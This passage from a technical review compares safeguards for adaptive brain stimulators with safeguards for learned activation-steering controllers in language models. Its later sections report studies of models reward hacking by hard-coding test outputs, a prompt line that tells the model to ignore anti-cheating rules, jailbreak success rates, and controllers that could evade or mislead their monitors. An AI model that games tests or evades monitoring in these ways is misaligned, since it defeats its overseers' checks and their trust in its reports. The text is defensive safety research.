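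### Adverse events and the long-term phase

Side effects of stimulation were most common while clinicians were still adjusting the controller. The table uses the FDA's counts for both cohorts. The last column is a rough rate, the number of events divided by the number of participants and the length of the phase.

| Phase | Length | Participants | Stimulation-related events | Events per person per month |
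|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous stimulation | About 1 month | 85 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Set-up and adjustment | Up to 2 months | 70 | 75 | At least 0.5 |
| Evaluation | 1 month per mode | 60 | 23 | 0.2 |
| Long-term follow-up | About 10 months | 59 | 24 | 0.04 |
| Extended phase | Varied | 54 | 29 | – |

More than half of the participants had at least one such event during set-up, most often worse Parkinson's symptoms or dyskinesia, even though stimulation stayed within the current limits and at charges far below those that injure tissue. By the long-term phase, the monthly rate had fallen to about what it was under continuous stimulation. This comparison needs caution because the trial admitted only people who were already stable on continuous stimulation, which kept the rate under continuous stimulation low. It also counted any complaint that led to reprogramming as an adverse event, which raised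 the rate under closed-loop stimulation, and people who did badly were more likely to leave before the later phases. Even so, the pattern suggests that a new controller needs the closest supervision in its first weeks. The FDA advises regular visits for at least two months and quick access to unscheduled ones.

Reprogramming, a change of mode or a temporary pause resolved most of the events. The *JAMA Neurology* report found no serious adverse events related to the device up to the end of long-term follow-up. The FDA's record covers a longer period and includes two such events, a fall and a spinal fracture, both in one participant during the extended phase. One participant died after choking, which the investigators judged unrelated to the treatment. In another case, a doctor withdrew a participant from the long-term phase after a fall, partly because the current had been higher overall under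 adaptive stimulation. An adaptive mode therefore doesn't always deliver less current, though a single case can't show that the higher current caused the fall.

There is little evidence beyond the first year. Quality-of-life scores stayed about the same during the ten months of follow-up. In the extended phase, the average score on a questionnaire rose from 25 to 30 and then to 33, where higher scores mean worse quality of life, but the number of people who answered fell from 35 to 26 and then to 12. The disease may have progressed, or those who were doing well may have had fewer recorded visits by the time the data were collected. Monje and colleagues point out that there is still no standard protocol for setting up adaptive stimulation, so results from the trial's specialist centres may not carry over to ordinary clinics.

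### What regulators ask of the maker

The FDA reviewed the adaptive mode as a new feature of an approved device. The electrodes, surgery, patients and pulse shape were the same as before, and the software could only choose currents within the clinician's range, so the FDA did not require Medtronic to repeat the animal and laboratory studies. Medtronic supplied the clinical trial, tests of the new software and a risk assessment of electromagnetic interference, which could prevent the device from reading the brain signal correctly.

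The FDA's 2023 guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* gives more general recommendations for closed-loop medical devices. The maker should explain how the sensor, the controller and the delivery of treatment work together, and what happens if the signal is noisy or missing. It should test the controller across the range of patients who will use it, for instance with computer models of patients, and provide a fallback mode. It should also consider that people supervising the device may trust the automation too much or lose track of what it is doing. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another way to show safety. The FDA's review of adaptive DBS does not list this document among those it applied, though the review contains several of the same ideas.

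IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, requires the maker to specify the intended response, including how far the controlled variable may overshoot and how quickly it should settle. The maker must show that the controller achieves this response despite disturbances and differences between patients, and must define the fallback mode and the conditions that trigger it. The standard belongs to a series for medical electrical equipment in general, and implanted parts have their own standards, so for a brain stimulator it is more a guide than the main rule.

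Both documents assume that the maker can describe how the controller behaves. Adaptive DBS meets this assumption easily because only the current adapts, and the rule that sets it stays the same until a clinician changes the thresholds. But if a controller kept learning after approval, the device in use would no longer be the one the regulator examined.

Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan for planned changes to software, including software that learns. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, calls for the maker to describe the changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and release each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A plan could allow a company to retrain its beta detector on more recordings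 and release the new version once it passes a set test. A plan for a controller that learns continuously inside a patient would be much harder to write, because the maker would have to foresee which changes learning might produce.

### Learning new settings within limits

Clinicians already search for better settings by trial and error, and an algorithm can do some of this for them. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how a patient responds to each setting, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, and uses both to choose the next setting to test. The ordinary version may try a harmful setting just because it knows little about it. The safe version adds a condition. It tests a setting x only if

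μ(x) + βσ(x) ≤ h,

where μ(x) is the predicted severity of side effects, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, β sets the degree of caution, and h is the highest acceptable severity.

Suppose a patient tolerates 2.0 milliamps, the limit h is 4 on a scale of 10, and β is 2. At 2.2 milliamps the model predicts a severity of 2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, which gives 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so the algorithm may test that setting. At 2.6 milliamps it predicts 2.5 with an uncertainty of 1.2, which gives 4.9, so the algorithm may not test that setting yet, although the prediction itself is below the limit. If the test at 2.2 goes well, the uncertainty at 2.6 may shrink enough to allow it later. The safe range thus grows outwards from a setting the patient is known to tolerate.

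Early results are encouraging. In 2024, Cole and colleagues tested a version called SAFE-OPT on rodents in which strong stimulation impaired spatial memory. It took about as long as ordinary Bayesian optimisation to find high settings that did not harm performance, and it stayed below each animal's harmful level. In 2022, Sarikhani and colleagues tested automatic programming of stimulators in 15 patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, using a smartwatch to measure tremor. The algorithm's best settings controlled tremor about as well as the clinicians' settings, and it needed fewer than 20 tests on average, even when it also had to find the safe range.

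Gao and colleagues used a stricter safeguard by never letting their learned controller exceed the current a clinician had chosen. Safe Bayesian optimisation can explore higher currents, but how well it protects patients depends on the accuracy of its model. The model assumes that similar settings have similar effects, so it could fail to predict a side effect that appears abruptly. The method also needs someone to measure the side effect soon after each change. That works for tremor, which responds within seconds or minutes, but not for dyskinesia that begins weeks after an increase in current. If the search had to wait three weeks after every setting to rule out late effects, testing 18 settings would take about a year.

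## What safeguards would an activation controller need?

An activation controller should in some respects be easier to make safe than a brain stimulator, because developers can test it much faster. They can copy the model, run a million conversations overnight, record every activation, and restart any conversation at the exact token where it went wrong. Nobody can do this with a patient, and a doctor may have to wait weeks to learn whether a new stimulation setting has late side effects.

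### Where the comparison with stimulators fails

Other differences make the controller harder to safeguard. In the ADAPT-PD trial, clinicians spent up to two months finding a narrow range of current that suited each participant. An activation controller would probably have the same limits for all its users, and millions of people might use it in one week for medical questions, poems and programming. A clinician who misjudges a threshold harms one patient, whereas a fault in a controller affects every user whose request triggers it, although the developer can withdraw the controller from everyone at once.

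Some of those users will be attackers. Unlike the heartbeats and signals from other devices that a stimulator has to cope with, attackers adapt to a system's weaknesses. They can send thousands of prompts and keep the ones that get past the controller. A safeguard that fails on one prompt in 10,000 may be good enough for ordinary users but still give an attacker enough failures to exploit.

The most serious difference from brain stimulation is that no strength of steering is known to be harmless in every case. The Shannon equation estimates how much charge brain tissue can take, whatever the stimulation is for, but no similar limit is known for activations. Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers by steering in random directions, and Cao and colleagues found more harm at a middle strength than at a high one. The danger depends on the direction, the layer and the prompt as well as the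 strength.

The general arrangement therefore carries over from medicine, with limits that the controller can't change, a known fallback and close supervision at the start. But only tests on language models can show whether a particular limit protects them.

### Limiting the size of a change

The simplest safeguard is a cap on length. If the controller proposes a change δ and the cap is m, the program applies

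δ · min(1, m/‖δ‖).

One safeguard is a cap on the size of the controller's changes to the activations. A cap of 4 would shorten a proposed change of length 10 to length 4 without altering its direction. The cap holds whatever the controller has learned, and it doesn't depend on a readout that could fail. It should apply to the sum of all the controller's changes at a token, because several small changes can add up to a large one.

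Capping a steering vector's length is a weak safeguard because length is a poor measure of harm. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to steer, while complex formatting rules often resisted steering. A cap loose enough for a difficult but harmless task could therefore also allow strong steering toward deception. The paper also concludes that a vector's direction matters far more than its length, but this supports the argument only indirectly, because the evidence is the distance between two sets of example activations, not the strength of the push.

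A better measure would take into account how much activations normally vary in the direction of the push. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, use the Mahalanobis length,

‖δ‖_Σ = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

where Σ is the covariance of the unsteered activations. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.5 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A push of 5 is half a standard deviation in the first case and ten in the second, yet a plain cap treats them alike. Meek and colleagues use this length to compare methods, and nobody seems to have tried it as a limit. It would keep a controller from producing bizarre activations, but a model's normal activations include those that lead to harmful answers.

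A cap on the change at each token also leaves the total unlimited, so a controller that acts 1,000 times in an answer can have a large effect through small changes. Developers could limit the total change in each answer, much as Scangos and colleagues set a daily limit for their patient with depression. The drawback, as in medicine, would be that the help stops once the limit is reached.

### Acting only when a condition is met

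A gate limits how often a controller acts. Conditional activation steering adds its refusal vector only if the prompt matches a stored pattern. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that the results depend heavily on the threshold and other settings.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens near the gate's boundary. It used 50 harmful requests per model that the model had answered. Each request had 19 generated harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours, five that kept the request's structure and five that reused its alarming words. A good intervention would make the model refuse the harmful requests and answer the neighbours. The table compares four methods. "Always on" adds a refusal vector to every prompt, and AdaSteer varies the strength according to how harmful the prompt looks.

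| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama: harmless answered | Llama: MMLU | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Gemma: harmless answered | Gemma: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Always on | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |
| Conditional steering | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
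| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |

Conditional steering raised refusal rates on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 26.3 points for Llama and 22.0 points for Gemma. MMLU didn't detect this problem, with scores falling by only 0.07 points for Llama and 0.52 for Gemma, because exam questions look nothing like harmful requests and so don't trigger the steering.

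*AlphaSteer* had the opposite problem in Gemma. The model refused few harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by 10.2 points. A developer needs both tests because the neighbour test counts refusals and doesn't measure the quality of the answers. The program that detected refusals also missed them more often than it mislabelled answers as refusals, so the real number of harmless prompts refused may be slightly higher.

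A gate can also decide separately at each token. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a classifier to tell honest from dishonest answers and took its decision boundary m as the threshold. A token with projection ρ is steered only if ρ < m. They compared two rules for the size of the push:

push to a target s: s − ρ
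mirror across the boundary: 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 2, s = 6 and α = 1, a token with a readout of −1 moves to 6 under the target rule and to 5 under the mirror rule, so the two rules barely differ. A token at 1.9 moves to 6 under the target rule but only to 2.1 under the mirror rule, while a token at 2.1 doesn't move under either. A tiny difference in the readout can therefore determine whether the target rule makes a large change or none.

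In Llama 3.3 70B, activations on neutral text lay below or near the honesty boundary, so the gate opened on ordinary questions and the target rule reduced the model's abilities. The mirror rule preserved them better, probably because it barely changes activations near the boundary. On MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, the target rule raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 percent, and the mirror rule raised it to 75.5 percent. Adding a fixed vector everywhere also restored honesty in the main experiments, but it reduced abilities the most and made long conversations more repetitive.

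### Capping a single direction

Activation capping keeps the projection on the assistant direction above a threshold, so it acts on the readout as well as the dose. *The Assistant Axis* set that threshold using projections from 912,000 responses in which the models played various characters or themselves. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability of the four tested (1st, 25th, 50th and 75th). Several neighbouring layers had to be capped at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, presumably because later layers can undo a change made at only one layer.

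Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, so after a 60 percent reduction in harmful answers, roughly 26 to 35 percent would still succeed. The cap's threshold, the 25th percentile, is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the cap probably acts on many harmless tokens, even though the ability tests showed no loss.

All of this calibration was in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured where Qwen 3 32B's default activations lie in 31 languages. Only the English ones were above the English threshold. In the other 30 languages, the cap would raise the projection of a typical activation even when the user's question was innocent, with the largest increases in languages with little text on the web. The cap would therefore no longer be selective in those 30 languages,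 much like the stimulators that Busch and colleagues found stuck at a limit because their thresholds didn't suit the patient.

Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap in these languages, so its effect on answers is unknown. They found that the direction also differs between languages, with a cosine similarity to the English one of 0.911 in Spanish but 0.378 in Swahili. But strong steering towards the assistant reduced harmful answers about as much with the English direction as with each language's own. This suggests that separate thresholds for each language are more urgent than separate directions. All the prompts were machine translations that nobody checked, which may account for some of the differences, especially in languages that the translator handles less well.

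### Keeping activations in a permitted region

Instead of limiting the change, a safeguard can limit where the activation ends up. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear probe at each layer to predict a property of the text, such as toxicity. The permitted region contains every activation x with a score σ(w·x) of at most p. If x lies outside, the program adds the smallest vector that brings it back:

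θ = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − w·x] / ‖w‖² · w.

Suppose the limit p is 0.1, w·x is 1 and ‖w‖² is 4. The activation's score is then 0.73. Since log(p/(1 − p)) is about −2.2, θ is −0.8w. Adding θ lowers w·x to −2.2 and the score to the limit of 0.1. The controller doesn't change an activation that is already inside the region.

The guarantee covers the activations but not the text. In tests on three models, the corrected activations always had permitted scores, and stricter limits made the text less toxic, but even the strictest settings didn't remove toxicity completely. The mismatch between activations and text was largest on unfamiliar material. Cheng and Amo Alonso steered models from English to Spanish and had a separate classifier estimate the probability that the output was Spanish. For Gemma 2 2B, the average probability was 0.913 on familiar kinds of text, 0.607 on parliamentary debates and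 0.287 on programming examples. Llama and Mistral did much better on the programming examples, at 0.889 and 0.931. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead of Spanish, and an operator watching only the probe scores would not have noticed, because the method keeps those scores within the limits by construction.

A straight boundary may also be too simple. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, learn a curved one, using a function b(h) that is positive in the safe region and negative outside. For a change u from one token to the next, they require

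∇b(h) · u ≥ −α b(h).

If α is 0.5 and b is 2, b may fall by at most 1 at this step. At the boundary it may not fall at all, and at −2 it must rise by at least 1. The controller therefore has less freedom closer to danger. The method substantially reduced harmful answers across four model families and ten kinds of attack.

Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the learned boundary captures what they meant by safe. It may not do so for individual tokens, because the training labels apply to whole answers, so every token in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including the harmless ones. The rule also relies on a local approximation, which is less accurate for large steps.

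Either kind of region could serve as a shield around a learned controller. The controller would propose a change, and a separate program would correct the result before the next layer received it. Because the shield acts last, no reward could teach the controller to override it at that layer. Later layers might still rebuild what the shield removed. A controller trained with the shield in place could also learn to look for harmful activations inside the permitted region.

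Engineers can make stronger safety guarantees when they know how a system moves. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a learned policy for a small drone chooses only among actions that the designers have certified in advance. The reward contains no safety penalty because safety doesn't depend on what the policy learns. The equivalent for a language model would be a list of approved features. Ferrao and colleagues got mixed results when they tried something similar by training their adapter without style features. But nobody has equations that could certify a feature, let alone a combination of them.

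### A cap against reward hacking

In October 2026, Meek and colleagues tested capping against reward hacking on long programming tasks. They gave Qwen3.5 27B problems whose tests contained errors, so it could pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. The model worked as an agent with tools for up to 120 turns. They also gave it the original, solvable versions to see whether capping reduced its ability.

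To find the direction v, they compared passages in which the model decided to cheat with passages in which it explicitly declined. During reasoning they then applied

h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ) v

at one layer. With τ at −8, a projection of 3 falls by 11, and a projection of −10 stays the same. They compared this cap with adding a fixed multiple of v, with an optimised vector that they trained to make refusals to cheat more likely, and with written rules in the prompt.

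| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Fixed vector, strength −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 problems. Even if all 60 runs were independent, observing no cheating would be compatible with a true cheating rate of 5 percent. Two runs on the same problem are not fully independent, which adds to the uncertainty. The solve rates are uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so a moderate loss of ability could go unnoticed.

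The table shows that steering can reduce reward hacking, but it gives no clear reason to prefer a cap, because a fixed vector did just as well. A cap changes fewer tokens and should therefore have fewer side effects, but this experiment was too small to show such a difference.

Written rules in the prompt worked almost as well as steering. Meek and colleagues object that prompts are easy to undermine. When they added a sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that kept it from passing the tests, most of the rules' benefit disappeared. They did not report the same attack on the steered model, so their results don't yet show that steering is more robust.

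Using this direction to push the model away from cheating also pushes it partly towards finishing its turn and submitting what it has. That counts as honesty when the problem is impossible, but it could also make the model give up early on a hard problem that is solvable. The solve rates show no clear sign of this.

The method also needed recalibration for a new subject. After the researchers chose a new strength using 91 other examples, the fixed vector reduced cheating from 42 to 28 percent on 309 everyday writing tasks with flawed grading. A vector optimised for these tasks reduced it to 6 percent but raised the share of broken answers from 4 to 11 percent. The researchers tested only one model, and one direction at a time. They didn't use the readout in any training reward, so the results don't cover a controller rewarded for lowering it.

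### Training under a limit on harm

The safeguards so far correct a controller after it has chosen. Constrained training tries to give it better choices to begin with. Let R(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, C(π) its average measured harm, and d the highest acceptable harm. The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price λ:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[C(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0.

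Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price,

λ ← max(0, λ + η[C(π) − d]).

Suppose the limit on harm is 1 percent, the measured rate is 3 percent and η is 10. Then λ rises by 0.2, and the penalty for harm increases in the next round. When harm falls below the limit, λ falls too. Designers therefore don't have to guess a penalty in advance, but λ responds late and can overshoot. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), on self-driving cars, adjusts λ with a PID controller, the kind used in steering across layers.

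The earlier example with quality q and style s shows how little a good constraint can cost. The proxy's gradient is (1, 3) and the true value's is (1, −0.5). A step of length one along the proxy gradient raises the proxy by 3.16 and lowers the true value by 0.16. Now forbid any loss of true value:

maximise q + 3s subject to q − 0.5s ≥ 0 and q² + s² = 1.

The solution lies on the boundary, where q is half of s. This gives the direction (1, 2)/√5, and the proxy rises by

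(1 + 3 × 2)/√5 = 7/√5 ≈ 3.13.

The constraint costs only 0.03 of the proxy gain, about 1 percent. The price that produces this direction is λ = 0.4, because

(1, 3) + 0.4 × (1, −0.5) = (1.4, 2.8),

which points the same way as (1, 2). If designers demand a real improvement of 0.5, the best step is (0.8, 0.6) and the proxy gain falls to 2.6. That is a larger sacrifice, but the reader now benefits.

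The constraint works only if the designers know the harmful direction. Suppose they underestimate the harm of style and estimate the true gradient as (1, −0.2). A step along the proxy gradient then appears to raise the value, because 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 is positive. The constraint never takes effect, so the controller takes the same step it would have taken without it. With an estimate of (1, −0.4), the constraint takes effect but still permits a loss of about 0.09. A real controller can move in thousands of directions, and designers will have measured the harm of only some.

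A bound on C(π) may also fail if a monitor measures the harm, because training can teach the controller to cause harm that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues found that models learned to cheat in ways their monitor missed.

Another weakness is that the bound applies to an average. The controller in the earlier testing example would satisfy a limit of 0.1 percent, even though it fails 20 percent of the time in the contexts that trigger it. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), which concerns power grids, includes a penalty that partly addresses this. It averages

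max(0, Q − ε),

where Q is the predicted harm of an action and ε the tolerated level. If one action has a predicted harm of 0 and another of 4 percent, their average is 2 percent and satisfies a limit of 2 percent. The formula still penalises the dangerous action, because the harmless one can't cancel it. *SteinGate* (2026) pays attention to the worst outcomes for a similar reason, and reports that it avoids violations common in methods that adjust a price.

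Constraints may also fail during training. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) points out that they don't necessarily prevent individual dangerous actions before the policy has learned what is dangerous. This hardly matters if a language model is in a sealed test environment, but it would if the model could send emails or run code outside it.

Designers can also build in a limit without a penalty. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates ordinary training steps with steps that pull a policy's actions towards a known safe set. In simulated car racing, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15 to 1 percent, about a sixth of the share with the best penalty, and lap times stayed the same. The conditions of the paper's mathematical analysis did not hold in that task, and the gain came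 from the data collected during training. The method also assumes that designers can describe the safe set, which is much harder for a conversation than for a race track.

### Running a controller

Most operational safeguards come from medicine and engineering, and their value for activation controllers is debatable. The first is to freeze the controller once it has passed its tests, so that users get the version the developers approved. Cao and colleagues add that a safety evaluation should cover the steering users will actually get. However, attackers can keep changing their methods while the frozen controller stays the same.

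A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. The same controller that produces 1,000 harmful answers a day at full scale would produce ten if it handled only 1 percent of the traffic. If reviewers read 500 steered answers a day, they would see a harmful one every two days on average and have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within six days. By then the small release would have produced about 60 harmful answers, compared with 6,000 for a full release. This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise harmful answers and that early users resemble later ones, though later users may include more attackers.

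Developers should log each intervention and the versions of the model, the controller and the limits, so that they can reproduce a failure. They should also log how often a cap or shield overrides the controller. If overrides rise from 2 to 15 percent of tokens, the users, the model or an attacker's methods have probably changed, and somebody needs to respond because logging alone doesn't prevent failures.

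A mechanism for shutting off the controller needs information that the controller can't falsify. The controller doesn't directly change activations below the lowest layer it modifies, so it can influence a monitor there only through the words the model writes. However, the behaviour being monitored may be harder to detect in those low layers. A monitor above the lowest modified layer reads altered activations. The controller's reward also shouldn't depend on the monitor's output, and a separate program should carry out the shut-off. A simple rule, such as stopping after 200 interventions in one answer, doesn't depend on activations, but it treats useful and harmful interventions the same way.

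Finally, a change to either the model or the controller means repeating the tests. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, show why this includes the safeguards. Their simulated vehicle has a learned controller and a shield that keeps it farther from obstacles than its braking distance,

mv²/(2F),

where m is the mass, v the speed and F the braking force. For 1,000 kilograms, 10 metres per second and 5,000 newtons, the distance is 10 metres. If a heavier load raises the mass to 1,500 kilograms, the vehicle needs 15 metres, but a shield with the old mass still allows 10. Stolz and colleagues therefore recalculate the shield and recheck the controller's performance after each change, and retrain the controller if it falls short.

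Developers would have to measure a threshold again after an update, because a language model has no formula for recalculating it. Some directions still work after an update. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a copy that had become less honest after training on risky financial data. With the target rule, the copy's score on MASK rose from 46.2 to 79.4 percent. This result is a good reason to try an old direction on a new model, but developers would still need to test it. A new language or kind of task can also invalidate a threshold, even if the software stays the same.

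### Is it safe to switch a controller off?

When a patient pauses adaptive stimulation, the device continues at a fixed current that has already worked for that patient, but turning off an activation controller may remove a protection. Without the controller of Hegazy and colleagues, Llama would refuse 32 percent of toxic prompts instead of 93 percent, and an attacker who learned how to trigger the shut-off could cause this drop deliberately. The system can safely fall back to the unsteered model when the controller only improves mathematics, provided that developers have tested that model. A controller that prevents harm needs a more cautious fallback, such as ending the answer or passing the request to another model.

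The original model may not be available. Hsu and Yao trained their language model's weights together with the controllers, so removing the controllers leaves a model that wasn't meant to work alone. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning* describes the related risk that a policy may come to depend on an outside controller that intervenes often. A language model with frozen weights can't develop this dependence, which is a reason to freeze the weights and keep the original model available.

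The timing of a controller's withdrawal also matters. *RECREG* (2026) trains a separate backup policy that takes over whenever a shield overrides the main one. Its safety guarantee assumes that the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can stay within the limit, and a conversation may not be in such a state. Suppose an agent is moving files to a new server and has deleted the originals but not yet checked the copies. If the controller is withdrawn at that point, the unsteered model is left with a half-finished job and may misread the plan.

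If the model is only writing an answer, the operator can discard the text written under steering, delete the stored activations and let the fallback start again from the user's request. An agent may have already taken actions that restarting can't undo, such as deleting files, so it would be better to pause it before its next action and ask a person. These are reasonable proposals, but no study of learned activation controllers described here has tested them.

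The table lists the safeguards and the evidence for each. "Tested" means researchers tried the safeguard on a language model's activations, nearly always with a fixed or hand-designed rule rather than a controller trained by reward. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from medicine, robotics or general reasoning.

| Risk | Safeguard | Status | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large changes | Cap on length, budget per answer | Analogy | Current limits and daily caps in patients | Small changes in a bad direction can do harm |
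| Needless intervention | Gate on the prompt or token | Tested | Better abilities than constant steering in Canesse and colleagues and Herbster and colleagues | Refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Drift into harmful characters | Activation capping | Tested | Nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers in *The Assistant Axis* | English thresholds don't fit the other 30 languages tested by Yoo and colleagues |
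| Activations linked to harmful text | Permitted region | Tested | Activations stay inside in Cheng and Amo Alonso; fewer successful attacks in Tran and colleagues | Text can be wrong while the activations are permitted |
| Cheating on flawed tests | Cap or vector against cheating | Tested | Cheating falls from 27 percent to between 0 and 10 percent, depending on the setting, in Meek and colleagues | One model, 60 runs per setting, new settings for a new subject |
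| Reward that favours harm | Constrained training | Analogy for controllers | Fewer violations in simulated driving and other control tasks | Needs a measure of the harm that training can't exploit |
| Harm by a vector's unsafe component | Removal of that component | Tested | Lower attack success in Li and Kasneci | Needs separate training for each vector |
| Changes after approval | Frozen policy, retesting | Analogy | Fixed rules in adaptive DBS; rechecked shields in Stolz and colleagues | New users and attacks can invalidate old tests |
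| Rare faults that tests miss | Staged release, logging | Analogy | Close supervision during set-up in ADAPT-PD | Reviewers have to recognise the harm |
| Controller that misleads its monitor | Independent shut-off | Analogy | Separate shields and backup policies in robotics | The controller still influences the words the monitor reads |
| Harm caused by switching off | Tested fallback, pause before the next action | Analogy | Return to fixed stimulation in patients | No tests of withdrawal during real tasks |
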